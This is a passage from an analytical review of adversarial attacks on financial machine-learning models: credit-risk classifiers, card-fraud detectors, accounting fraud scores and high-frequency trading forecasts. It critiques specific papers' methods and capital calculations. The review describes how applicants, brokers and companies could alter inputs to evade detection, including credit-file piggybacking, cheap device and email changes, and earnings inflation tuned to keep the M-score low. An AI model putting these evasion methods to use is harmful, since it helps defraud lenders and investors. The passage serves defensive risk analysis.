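Baviskar's other results fit this explanation. Under attack, the highest predicted PDs exceeded the actual default rates. The lowest-cost cut-off also moved up, as expected if borrowers with a predicted PD of 10% now often have a lower real risk. The paper reports more missed defaults among high-risk accounts and concludes that the lender would underestimate its losses. That may be true of those accounts even though the total is overstated. A lender should worry about those accounts most, but the paper doesn't give their expected loss separately.

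Bootstrap intervals (ranges obtained by resampling the test records many times) for expected loss with and without the attack don't overlap, so the 5% increase is unlikely to be an accident of which borrowers were in the test set. This doesn't show that the lender would lose 5% more money, because resampling the same predictions keeps any errors in them. The claim that adversarial training reduces expected loss under attack has a similar weakness, because a model that gave every borrower a probability of default (PD) of zero would also reduce calculated expected loss to zero, even if borrowers still defaulted.

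It is also unclear what the VaR figure measures. Baviskar defines VaR on the loss of the whole portfolio but doesn't explain where the distribution of those losses comes from. For comparison, 1,000 independent loans of $10,000, each with a PD of 8% and a 60% loss on default, have an expected loss of $480,000 and a 95% VaR of about $565,000, which is 1.2 times the expected loss. Baviskar's VaR is 2.5 times the expected loss. The higher ratio could come from correlated defaults, from a few very large loans, or from taking the 95th percentile across individual loans, which isn't the portfolio's VaR.

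In a sweep over budgets, AUROC falls from 0.735 with no attack to about 0.712 at ε = 0.01, 0.658 at 0.05 and about 0.56 at 0.10. The first small change does the most damage for its size, lowering AUROC by 0.023 per hundredth of ε, compared with 0.014 between 0.01 and 0.05 and 0.020 between 0.05 and 0.10. Baviskar says performance collapses more sharply from 0.05 onwards, which is true only in comparison with the middle range.

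The paper shows some signs of haste. The inverted cut-off formula from the first section may not have affected the results, because the software finds the cut-off by trying many values. One reference has a row of x's instead of an identifying number, so readers can't easily check the cited work on realistic constraints.

### Expected loss triples and VaR stays still

For the LendingClub paper, Baviskar sorted loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to move. He classed the 166,027 loans made when the VIX was below 15 as calm and the 100,976 made when it was above 20 as stressed, and left out the rest. Each group had its own test set of 2,000 loans and its own model, built with LightGBM, a tree-based method like XGBoost. The attack was PGD with ε = 0.1.

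| | Calm, original | Calm, attacked | Stressed, original | Stressed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.0000 | 0.9554 | 1.0000 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 59.4% | 99.7% | 61.6% |
| Expected loss per loan | $157 | $491 | $162 | $482 |
| 95% VaR | 0.4477 | 0.4477 | 0.4476 | 0.4474 |

Baviskar says VaR held steady because the attack shifts the average loss but not the tail. A simpler explanation is that VaR had almost no room to rise. The reported figure of 0.4477, which isn't in dollars, looks like PD × LGD for the loan at the 95th percentile, with an LGD of 45%. About 17% of the loans defaulted, and the model correctly classified nearly all of them, so the loan at the 95th percentile already had a PD of almost 100% before the attack. Because PD can't exceed 100%, VaR calculated this way can't exceed 0.45.

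The dollar figures are also odd. With a default rate of 17.4% and an LGD of 45%, an expected loss of $157 implies an average exposure of about $2,000. The mean LendingClub loan in Niewzwaag and colleagues' data was $14,114, which would give an expected loss of about $1,100 per loan. Baviskar says that exposure is the loan amount, but the results seem to use a smaller amount. Correcting this might not change the percentage increases, but it would change the paper's estimate of $3.3 million in extra losses on 10,000 loans.

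We can use the paper's error rates to work out what a lender would have experienced. The three cut-offs tested appear to be PDs of 50%, 90% and 95%, although Baviskar describes them as the 50th, 90th and 95th percentiles of predicted risk. They can't be percentiles, because a lender that flags only the riskiest 10% of loans, when 17.4% default, must miss at least 43% of defaulters, and the paper reports missing 2.9%. At a PD cut-off of 50%, the calm model missed 3 of the 348 defaulters in its test set, and those 3 errors in 2,000 loans match the reported accuracy exactly.

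On that reading, the attack raised the number of missed defaulters from 3 to 8 and caused the model to reject about half of the borrowers who would have repaid. A lender using this model would have cut its lending from 1,655 loans to around 836. Reported expected loss tripled because the formula includes the roughly 800 good borrowers whom the model now rated as high-risk, even though the lender would have refused them. The lender would mainly have lost business, with a small rise in defaults.

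### A perfect score before the attack

An AUROC of 1.0000 means that, to four decimal places, the model ranked every defaulter in the test set above every borrower who repaid. Nobody can predict default that accurately from a loan application. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models on credit-card accounts in Taiwan and got AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Baviskar's own neural network had an AUROC of 0.735.

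The likely cause is that the inputs included information recorded after the loans had gone bad. Loan datasets often contain such information, for example the amount recovered from a defaulter. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on loans from Bondora, a European lending platform, in *PaMIR*, a collection of 19 public credit datasets. A model given 46 facts known at the time of application had an AUROC of 0.768, while one given 30 of the columns filled in later had an AUROC of 1.000.

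These 30 columns had all passed an earlier check that removed any column able to predict default almost perfectly by itself. Liashkov and colleagues now ask whether the lender could have known each column's value when scoring the application. This can be hard to judge, because a recorded value may have changed since then. In a set of US small-business loans, 3.6% of loans whose recorded term was a multiple of 12 months defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the rest. Loans that ran their full course had terms in whole years, and the recorded terms of failed loans had evidently changed from their original values.

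Other researchers using LendingClub data remove such columns first. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) drops the last payment amount and the fee for collecting a charged-off debt, among others, and *The Challenger* (2025) excludes variables with information from after the loan was issued. Baviskar doesn't list the inputs, so the leak isn't certain, but the paper's explanation for the perfect score, "high separability of the sampled features", is hard to accept. The paper treats that score as a clean baseline for the attack.

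A leak would also make the attack meaningless as a model of fraud, since an applicant can't alter a recovery payment that hasn't happened yet. It might also explain how the attack worked. Since tree models have no gradient, Baviskar estimates one by raising each input by 0.0001 and checking whether the prediction changes. For most inputs it wouldn't, because a tree's output changes only when an input crosses one of its splits, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. A column of recoveries could be an exception. It is zero for every repaid loan, so if the tree separates zero from any positive amount, even an increase of 0.0001 would make a good loan look like a default. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results, in which the model rejected hundreds of good borrowers and missed only a handful of extra defaulters.

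### Are models weaker in turbulent markets?

Baviskar's main conclusion is that attacks do nearly twice as much damage in stressed markets. This is based on the Risk Amplification Factor, which divides the fall in AUROC under stress by the fall without it (0.0877 / 0.0446 = 1.97). The paper contains enough data to calculate the same ratio for other kinds of damage. The counts of missed defaulters below are reconstructed from the paper's percentages, and their ratios are adjusted for the slightly different number of defaulters in each test set.

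| Damage from the attack | Calm | Stressed | Stressed ÷ calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 | 1.97 |
| Fall in accuracy | 0.4045 | 0.3815 | 0.94 |
| Rise in reported expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 | 0.96 |
| Extra defaulters missed, 50% cut-off | 5 | 15 | 2.9 |
| Extra defaulters missed, 90% cut-off | 15 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Extra defaulters missed, 95% cut-off | 15 | 17 | 1.1 |

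Stressed markets look much worse on two of the six measures and about the same on the rest. The paper's "near-threefold amplification" of missed defaults comes from comparing 15 borrowers with 5, and the amplification almost disappears at the other two cut-offs. The calm model did slightly worse in dollar terms, which Baviskar attributes to slightly lower exposure per loan in the stressed sample.

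The gap in AUROC is probably too large to be explained by which 2,000 loans happened to be in each test set, although a rough calculation gives a range of 1.3 to 3 for the factor. But the comparison doesn't establish that market stress caused the gap. It involves two different models, one trained on 65,000 more loans than the other, and attacks can affect two models differently for reasons unrelated to the economy. Baviskar could have checked this by training several models on equal samples from each period and testing each model on both periods. The stress was also mild. The United States had no recession in 2014 or 2015, and the default rates of the two groups were 17.4% and 18.2%.

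Dividing one fall by another hides the size of the damage. If an attack lowered AUROC by 0.001 in calm markets and 0.004 in stressed ones, the factor would be 4, even though both falls would be too small for a lender to notice. To know whether attacks cost more in bad times, a bank needs the true loss in each period, in money, on the loans it would have made.

### Explanations as an early warning

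Both papers suggest that a model's explanations change before its predictions fail, so a bank could monitor the explanations for signs of an attack. Baviskar averages three scores into a Semantic Robustness Index (SRI). Two of them compare the SHAP values of the original and altered records, where each SHAP value is the share of the prediction assigned to an input. The first is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the two sets of values have nearly the same proportions, and the second is the correlation between the rankings of the inputs. For the third score, a language model rates how consistent the two explanations are when written out in words. Baviskar proposes that the bank monitor the model more closely when the SRI is below 0.75, review it by hand below 0.65, and stop using it below 0.50.

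Under attack, the SRI was 0.68 in stressed markets and 0.90 in calm ones. The calm figure is a serious problem for the proposal because the same attack cut the calm-market model's accuracy from 99.9% to 59.4%, yet the index stayed well above the level that would have triggered an alert.

The papers don't show that explanations change first. Showing this would require measuring the SRI and AUROC under attacks of increasing strength, and the LendingClub paper reports only one strength. Its evidence is that the SRI fell by 24% and AUROC by only 9%. But the 24% is the difference between calm and stressed markets, while the 9% is the difference between original and attacked inputs. Percentage changes in the two scores also aren't comparable. Baviskar makes the same claim about the neural network without giving any SRI values.

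SHAP values can also change without an attack. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions of the same model five times. For a transformer on one credit dataset, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. On a smaller set of German loans, it stayed the same about 96% of the time. The variation comes from random sampling, which SHAP uses to save computation. Decision trees have an exact version, so the LendingClub results may not be affected, but those for the neural network probably are. Retraining adds more variation. Across Lin and Wang's 100 models, how consistently SHAP ranked an input depended on how important the input was.

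Rankings are especially unstable when inputs are close in importance. Suppose four inputs have SHAP values of 0.30, 0.29, 0.05 and 0.04, and a tiny change swaps the first two. The cosine similarity is still 0.999, but the rank correlation drops to 0.8. A bank would therefore need to know how much the SRI varies between two runs on unaltered records before it could interpret a score of 0.68.

The larger obstacle is that the SRI compares an altered record with its original, which the bank doesn't have. If it did, it could just compare the two incomes. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, avoid the need for the original by comparing a record's SHAP values with those typical of records that get the same prediction. An applicant whose approval depended on different inputs from most approvals would stand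 out. They tested the method on data about Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video quality, so its value for loans is unknown.

### Capital on a misread loan

A better calculation starts from the PD the bank believes and the PD the borrower really has, and puts both through the same model of portfolio losses. The Basel Committee's capital formula is a convenient choice because banks already use it. For a retail loan, the capital per dollar of exposure is

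K = LGD × N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ] − PD × LGD

Here N is the normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse. The formula assumes that a borrower's finances depend partly on the economy and partly on personal luck, and that the borrower defaults if the combination falls below a threshold. G(PD) sets the threshold, and the correlation R determines the weight of the economy. In a large portfolio, personal luck averages out and only the economy matters. The formula therefore assumes a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, and the N term is the default rate in that year. The last term subtracts expected loss, which capital isn't meant to cover.

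Each of the 50 attackers in the earlier example borrowed $10,000, with an apparent PD of 8%, a true PD of 25% and an LGD of 60%. With R = 0.15, the Basel value for mortgages, 41.1% of borrowers with a PD of 8% default in a one-in-1,000 bad year. To cover that year's losses, the bank needs $2,464 per loan, of which $480 is expected loss and $1,984 is capital. At the true PD, 71.4% default and the bank needs $4,287, of which $1,500 is expected loss and $2,787 is capital. The bank therefore underestimates expected loss by $1,020 and holds $803 too little capital on each loan.

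The same model gives the other measures. The amounts are what one loan adds to each figure for a large portfolio.

| Per $10,000 loan | At the apparent PD of 8% | At the true PD of 25% | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $480 | $1,500 | $1,020 |
| 95% VaR | $1,214 | $2,903 | $1,689 |
| 95% ES | $1,546 | $3,316 | $1,770 |
| 99.9% VaR | $2,464 | $4,287 | $1,823 |

In this calculation, the attack leads the bank to understate all four figures, and the dollar error grows further into the tail. If all its loans were like these, the $2,464 per loan meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand would fall short in about one year in nine. The effect on the bank as a whole is much smaller because the other 800 loans are sound, and its reserves would fall short in about one year in 650.

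The size of the shortfall depends on the correlation, R. The mortgage value of R is high for a personal loan. For most other retail loans, the Basel Committee uses a correlation that falls from 16% to 3% as PD rises. With that correlation, capital is about $758 at a PD of 8% and $1,163 at a PD of 25%, a shortfall of $405. The Committee's current rules still have separate functions for mortgages, revolving credit and other retail loans.

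A bank also shouldn't look only at capital. If the borrower's true PD were 60%, the mortgage formula would give capital of $2,053, barely more than the $1,984 at 8%, because so many of these borrowers default in an ordinary year that a terrible year can't add much to the losses. The error would show up in expected loss, which would be $3,600 rather than the $480 the bank had recorded.

Borrowers who would have got their loans anyway can also leave the lender short of capital. If 100 of them each make a PD of 4% look like 2%, as in the earlier example, the capital the lender holds on each loan falls from $1,404 to $938, a total shortfall of $46,600.

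### When many people attack at once

The calculation so far treats the number of attackers as fixed. This is a fair approximation if applicants decide independently whether to cheat, because about the same share of a large portfolio will cheat every year. A lender can measure the resulting losses and charge for them. The danger is greater when cheating spreads, for example because a broker finds answers that work and uses them for every client.

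Suppose the lender with 800 sound loans also approves 20 disguised borrowers every year, each with a true expected loss of $1,500. Ignoring random variation in defaults, it loses $192,000 + $30,000 = $222,000 a year. Now suppose that nobody cheats in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth all 200 risky applicants disguise themselves. The average number of attackers is still 20 and the average loss is still $222,000, but the lender loses $192,000 in most years and $492,000 in the tenth. Its 95% VaR and ES both rise from $222,000 to $492,000. Expected loss would be the same in both cases, even if the lender calculated it using everyone's true PD.

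The loss is larger if the wave of cheating comes just before a recession, which is plausible because easy credit and weak checks often go together. In the one-in-a-thousand bad year used in the Basel formula, the 200 disguised loans would lose about $857,000 instead of $300,000.

People who cheat in the same way may also have more in common than other borrowers. They may work for the same struggling employer, or have bought flats in the same overpriced development through the same broker. Their defaults would then be more closely linked than the formula assumes. If the correlation, R, were 0.30 instead of 0.15, the capital needed on a loan with a PD of 25% would rise from $2,787 to $3,829.

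The Basel formula doesn't account for any of this, because the Basel Committee designed it so that the capital for a loan depends only on that loan. Fifty loans from one dishonest broker need the same capital as fifty unconnected loans with the same PDs. The Committee expects banks to manage such concentrations separately, under their regulators' supervision. It also says it set the confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to allow for errors in banks' own estimates. That margin will help with honest errors, which make some estimates too high and others too low, but applicants who want a loan all push their PDs down, so the errors they cause don't offset each other.

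## How much is an attack worth to the attacker?

How many applicants falsify their inputs, and by how much, depends partly on whether doing so is profitable. A limit of 0.1 standard deviations on changes to the inputs can't reflect this, because it is the same for someone who wants $500 and someone who wants $500,000. Kireev and colleagues measure changes in money instead. They assign a cost to every change to a record and, in one version of their model, a value to every successful attack.

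### Two kinds of attacker

Let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning record x into x′. A cost-bounded attacker looks for any feasible record that satisfies

F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where F is the model's decision, y is the correct one, and ε is now a sum of money. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual changes, so altering five inputs uses up more of the budget than altering one. Raising an input can cost more than lowering it, and a change of category can have a price too.

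A utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g(x), which is what a successful attack brings in. The profit, or utility, is

u(x, x′) = g(x) − c(x, x′)

and the attacker goes ahead only if it is at least τ, the smallest profit worth the trouble. If the changes don't affect the gain, the attacker can spend up to g(x) − τ, so the budget grows with the size of the loan.

Suppose the lender has refused two applicants, one for $2,000 and one for $50,000, and each would need $1,500 of false documents to change the decision. A cost-bounded attacker with a budget of $1,000 attacks neither loan, and one with a budget of $2,000 attacks both. A utility-bounded attacker with a margin of $1,000 ignores the small loan, where the profit would be $500. It attacks the large one for a profit of $48,500, and would have spent up to $49,000 to get it.

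Kireev and colleagues look for cheap attacks with a greedy search that changes one input at a time, always choosing the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. The search needs only the model's scores, so it also works on decision trees. Its attacks cost on average 1.8 times as much as the cheapest possible attack, but at least half of them cost the minimum.

### What the attacks earned

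Kireev and colleagues attacked logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet (a neural network designed for tables), using about 600,000 card transactions from IEEE-CIS and 300,000 home-loan applications from the lender Home Credit. They estimated the prices themselves, some from darknet markets.

| Data | Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Type of device | $0.10 |
| Card payments | Email domain | $0.20 |
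| Card payments | Type of card | $20 |
| Home loans | Day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Home loans | Phone details | $10 |
| Home loans | Ownership of a car | $100 |
| Home loans | Level of education | $1,000 |
| Home loans | Income | $1 per extra $1 |
| Home loans | Outside credit score | $10,000 for each step halfway to the maximum |

The average successful card attack earned between about $10 and $125, depending on the model. TabNet was the easiest to exploit, with almost every attempt succeeding. Logistic regression was much harder to fool, but it classified only 62% of transactions correctly even without an attack. On home loans, the average profit was 400,000 to 600,000 in the dataset's units. Kireev and colleagues left logistic regression out of the home loan test because it did no better than guessing.

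On the card data, changing all three inputs costs only $20.30. An attacker with $10 can't afford a new card but can change the device and the email domain for 30 cents in total. Averaged over the three models, attacks succeeded 45% of the time with a $10 budget and 57% with a $30 budget. Most of the successful frauds therefore cost almost nothing, and the profit mainly reflects the size of the payments. All three inputs are categorical, and the repaired attacks in *FraudBench* apparently never changed inputs of that kind.

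The $10,000 step in the loan data represents "piggybacking". *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes how US credit-repair companies, for a fee, add an applicant as an authorised user on a stranger's old, well-maintained card account. The good history enters the applicant's credit record, although their repayment behaviour hasn't changed. The paper cites an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit band. In Kireev and colleagues' model, one step raises a score from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.875. The applicant for $50,000 could pay for four steps, reaching 0.97, while the applicant for $2,000 couldn't pay for one.

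Kireev and colleagues chose $10,000 only as an illustration. They advise defenders to use the lowest plausible cost, because a model that withstands attackers with low costs will also withstand those with higher costs. The loan figures are in the dataset's own units, but the dollar costs seem to have been subtracted from them without conversion. If a unit were worth two cents, a single piggybacking step would cost 500,000 units and eliminate the profit from a typical attack.

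### From the attacker's profit to the lender's loss

Kireev and colleagues set the attacker's gain to the whole credit amount. This assumes that the attacker repays none of it, which is reasonable for a stolen card but not for most people who exaggerate on a loan application.

A newly approved loan increases the lender's exposure by the full credit amount. The attacker's profit is slightly lower than that amount because the attacker pays for the false documents. The lender's expected loss is usually much lower. For a loan of 500,000, with the 25% PD and 60% loss on default from the earlier lending example, it is 0.25 × 0.60 × 500,000 = 75,000. Treating the attacker's average profit as the lender's loss would overstate that loss more than sixfold.

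The average also covers only successful attacks, so it can rise while the total falls. Suppose 90 attackers each gain $100,000 and 10 each gain $1 million, with negligible costs. The average is $190,000 and the total is $19 million. If a defence stops the 90 smaller attacks, the average rises to $1 million, but the total falls to $10 million. A lender needs the total, or at least the success rate alongside the average.

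### Preparing for the wrong attacker

Kireev and colleagues also trained models against each kind of attacker and tested them against both. They compared the results with a simpler defence, blanking out every input that an attacker can change. This makes a model immune to the attacks but less accurate.

| Accuracy | Card payments | Home loans |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| All changeable inputs blanked out | 68.5% | 55.6% |
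| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.1% |

Accuracy falls severely for home loans because Kireev and colleagues treat 28 of the 33 inputs as changeable. Adversarial training is worthwhile only if it stays above the middle row.

Training against a cost-bounded attacker worked when the defender guessed the attacker's budget correctly. On the card data, it also helped against utility-bounded attackers, but with a training budget of $30 the model lost so much accuracy that blanking out the inputs worked better. A $30 budget pays for every possible change, so the model can't safely use any of the three inputs.

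On home loans, cost-bounded training barely helped against utility-bounded attackers, and in some cases the attackers' average profit increased. This is probably because the training budgets went no higher than about $10,000, while someone seeking a loan of 500,000 can profitably spend far more. Part of the increase may come from averaging over successful attacks only, since training with a small budget could stop only the small attacks, which would raise the average.

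Training against a utility-bounded attacker improved robustness against both kinds of attacker. On home loans, a margin of 1 million reduced the attacks' success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. With this margin, training alters only applications for more than 1 million, since smaller loans can't yield that much profit. The model probably learned from these few applications to rely less on inputs that everyone can change. Kireev and colleagues recommend this kind of training when the lender doesn't know which attacker to expect.

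The recommendation is weaker if attackers can choose the amount. In a further test on card payments, utility-bounded training still did better than no defence, but preparing for attackers who accept smaller profits didn't reliably give more protection. The test also assumed that raising a payment by $1 costs the attacker $1, so a bigger payment brought no extra profit. That assumption doesn't fit a thief with a stolen card, who pays nothing extra for a more expensive purchase.

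### When attempts can fail

The attackers in these experiments can query the model as often as they like before they act, so they never pay for a failed attempt. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) includes that risk in a simple condition. An attack is worth making only if

b × (1 − p) > c

where b is the benefit of success, p the chance that the defender blocks the attack, and c its cost. With a cost of $20, a $2,000 payment is worth attempting unless the chance of a block is 99% or more. For a $40 payment, the limit is 50%. A fraud filter with the same detection rate for all payments may therefore deter small frauds and leave the large ones profitable.

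*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a card fraudster can test the detection system only by making real payments. The bank may block the card after any attempt, and the fraudster has a limited number of cards. The attack uses reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to choose the payment details the fraudster controls. It does not need to see the card's payment history. It was effective on three datasets and against two detection systems. However, each accepted payment earns one point, whatever its amount.

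*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses real payments at Ant International, a payment company, to infer what fraudsters want instead of assuming it. The method looks for preferences that would explain fraudsters' choices, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejection. In one sequence, someone quickly tried several cards at a fixed amount and then tried again at a lower one. This suggests that some fraudsters accept a smaller gain for a better chance of success, a trade-off that a model with a fixed gain leaves out.

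He and colleagues used the inferred behaviour to generate extra examples of fraud and retrain two detectors. In a 30-day live test, the retrained detectors caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented a further $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment. If each payment had required a new $20 card, a one-in-five chance of being blocked would have made them unprofitable.

### Costs without prices

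Setting a price for every input takes work, and later research has often avoided it. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) discuss Kireev and colleagues' approach but replace the prices with a measure computed from the data, which makes it easy to apply to a new dataset. The measure combines the number of inputs changed with the size of the largest change, in standard deviations of that input. Because the result isn't an amount of money, it can't be compared with the value of a loan to show whether an attack would be profitable.

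*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that scores a model by how often attacks succeed and how much accuracy falls. It gives less weight to attacks that make implausibly large changes to a record. This score also leaves out the money at stake.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, score each individual change by time and difficulty instead of money. For each fraudulent website that a model catches, they find the set of changes with the lowest total score that would fool the model. They report what share of sites the model still catches at each limit on the attacker's total score. Four types of model all had an AUROC of at least 0.979, yet the median score needed to fool each one was only 2, where 1 is a change that takes no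 more than a day. Over 80% of the changes involved just three inputs, all easy to change.

Allagan and colleagues argue that no classifier can overcome this without changes to its inputs or their costs. They assume that some share of sites can fool each model with a single cheap change, so their proof doesn't rule out a model that ignores the inputs that are cheap to change. But ignoring those inputs amounts to removing them, and the figures for home loans show how much that can reduce accuracy.

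A lender could combine this method with Kireev and colleagues' profit condition. If mᵢ is the cheapest way for refused applicant i to get approved, and Aᵢ is the loan amount, then

exposure within reach = Σ Aᵢ over refused applicants for whom mᵢ ≤ Aᵢ − τ

If everyone who could make enough profit attacks and intends to keep the money, the exposure change for the two applicants who each need $1,500 of false documents is $50,000 with a margin of $1,000 and $52,000 with a margin of zero. A greedy search may overestimate mᵢ, in which case the true change is higher.

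### Companies that alter their own accounts

A company that publishes its own accounts can easily change an entry, but the entries have to agree with one another and not arouse suspicion. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Kukla and colleagues (2025) study US companies that want to report higher earnings per share while lowering their M-score, a widely used fraud score that combines eight ratios from a company's accounts. An M-score above −1.78 suggests manipulation.

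Inflating income conflicts with keeping the score below the warning line. One of the score's eight ratios is net income minus operating cash flow, divided by total assets, and its weight is 4.679. If a company with $100 million in assets invents $10 million of income without matching cash, this ratio alone raises the score by about 0.47. That could move the score from a fairly safe −2.20 to −1.73, above the warning line.

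Two accountants and a lawyer helped the researchers choose realistic changes. A company can move a dollar of production costs into administrative expenses, record maintenance as a purchase of equipment, or invent a sale and an unpaid invoice for it. Each change carries through to the related totals, so the accounts still balance. The researchers limited the change in any basic entry to between 5% and 40%.

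The attack repeatedly checks which of its two goals is lagging and concentrates on that one. It first puts the changes in earnings and fraud score on a logarithmic scale, so that a large change in earnings doesn't outweigh a small change in the fraud score. The test used 979 annual reports from 402 companies known to have committed fraud. Some of these reports may already have contained false figures, so the attack could be adding to an existing fraud.

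| Largest change to an entry | Both goals met | Average change in earnings per share | Average change in M-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | +33% | −9% |
| 10% | 61% | +43% | −12% |
| 20% | 66% | +52% | −14% |
| 40% | 64% | +58% | −16% |

Ordinary PGD aimed at earnings alone met both goals in only 9–13% of reports. The new attack's measured success rate falls slightly when the limit rises from 20% to 40%. Any change allowed under the lower limit is also allowed under the higher one, so the search must have missed some successful changes, and the true rate at 40% is at least 66%.

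Raff and colleagues calculate percentage changes in earnings by dividing each change by the average size of the old and new figures, so earnings that rise from $1.00 to $1.81 count as a 58% increase rather than the usual 81%. On this scale, tripling earnings is a 100% increase, and turning any loss into a profit is a 200% increase, even if the company goes from losing one cent per share to earning one. The paper's headline result is that companies could inflate earnings by 100–200% in about half of cases, which is well above the averages in the table.

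A company can also meet both goals and still look like a manipulator, because any fall in the M-score counts as a success, even one from −1.00 to −1.15. Adding a second fraud score made the attack harder. Only 27–37% of reports met all three goals when the attack didn't account for that score, compared with 43–63% when it did. Raff and colleagues didn't test whether the altered accounts would pass an audit, and they point out that auditors and journalists also catch fraud.

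They don't estimate what the higher earnings would be worth to the company either. One possible benefit is cheaper borrowing. According to *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* (2026), a credit rating one notch higher saves a BBB-rated company with $1 billion of debt between $2.5 million and $7.5 million a year. That is less than 1% of the debt, so treating the whole debt as the gain would greatly exaggerate this company's motive.

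### When the attacker's gain isn't the lender's loss

*Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) does not assume that one side's gain is the other's loss, and lending shows why. Suppose false documents cost $50 and change the outcome for a $10,000 loan. As in the earlier lending example, the lender earns about $667 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on an ordinary default.

| Attacker | Attacker's profit | Exposure change | Lender's result |
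|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who disappears with the money | $9,950 | +$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Applicant who lies but repays | Use of the money, minus interest and $50 | +$10,000 | +$667 |
| Broker with a 2% commission, whose client has a 25% PD | $150 | +$10,000 | −$1,000 on average |
| Approved borrower who makes a 4% PD look like 2% | $70 | $0 | −$120 |

Kireev and colleagues model the thief. The broker has much less to gain per loan and wouldn't spend more than $200 on false documents, but can repeat the attack for every client. A lender that assumed brokers would spend up to the value of the loan might guard against forged diplomas and overlook the cheap changes that a broker can make hundreds of times.

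An applicant who lies and then repays makes the lender money. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), a study of when lenders should tell applicants how to qualify, gives the bank one point for each repaid loan and takes one away for each default. How the applicant qualified doesn't directly affect the bank's score.

For the company with $1 billion of debt, its gain and its lenders' loss may be close in an ordinary year, because the interest it saves is interest they don't receive. But if the company fails and the lenders lose 45% of what it owes, their loss is $450 million, which is 60 to 180 times what the company saved in a year.

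## How do altered market data and news change trading positions?

Trading programs read public information, so anyone can alter their inputs by placing an order or publishing a post, whereas a loan applicant can alter only their own record. Someone who places an order to mislead a program also takes a risk that an applicant with a false payslip doesn't, because another trader may accept the order and leave them with shares they never wanted.

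Trading exposure has a direction as well as a size. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position, in which the trader sells borrowed shares, gains when it falls. Signed exposure counts a short position as negative, while gross exposure ignores the sign. The exposure-change formula for loans also works for signed exposure if the decision d can be −1 (short) as well as 0 or 1.

Suppose a fund goes $1 million long when its model forecasts a rise in a share and $1 million short when it forecasts a fall. The model has made 1,000 forecasts and got 530 right. An attacker changes one of the correct forecasts from +0.02% to −0.02%, and the share then rises by 3%.

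| | Original | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed exposure | +$1m | −$1m | −$2m |
| Gross exposure | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Result of the trade | +$30,000 | −$30,000 | −$60,000 |
| Accuracy over 1,000 forecasts | 53.0% | 52.9% | −0.1 points |

A risk report based on gross exposure would miss the attack completely, and hardly anyone would notice the fall in accuracy.

### Orders that change a forecast

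In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues attacked price forecasts through the order book, the exchange's public list of unfilled orders. They used a month of Nasdaq data from autumn 2019 for each of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. For every hundredth of a second, they averaged the prices at the ten best buy and ten best sell levels, weighted by the number of shares at each. From one minute of these averages, their models forecast whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

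An order can change the average order price, weighted by number of shares, before anyone trades. If traders offer to buy 10,000 shares at $8.99 and to sell 10,000 at $9.01, the average is $9.00. An offer to sell another 1,000 at $9.01 raises it to about $9.0005.

The researchers trained a linear model, an ordinary neural network and an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence step by step) for each stock. Accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They estimated a standard error of about half a percentage point from 10,000 test samples. But those samples came from only four hours of trading per stock, so many overlapped and the real uncertainty is larger. Some of the models may therefore have had no forecasting ability.

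Goldblum and colleagues measured the size of an attack in three ways.

| Measure | What it counts | Average in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | fall in the value of the attacker's cash and shares during the minute, before fees | under $1 |
| Capital required | value of all the orders the attacker places | $5,000 to $54,000 |
| Relative size | attacker's shares as a percentage of all shares on the book | up to 2.5% |

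The researchers capped the attacker's capital at $100,000 and searched for orders that would make a correct forecast wrong. For comparison, they placed random orders worth more than $2 million.

| Stock and model | Accuracy before | After random orders | After chosen orders | Capital for chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
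| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| General Electric, neural network | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| Nvidia, neural network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

Nvidia was much harder to attack than Ford because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and far fewer changed hands. An attacker can add only whole shares, so the attack could change Nvidia's average price only in large steps.

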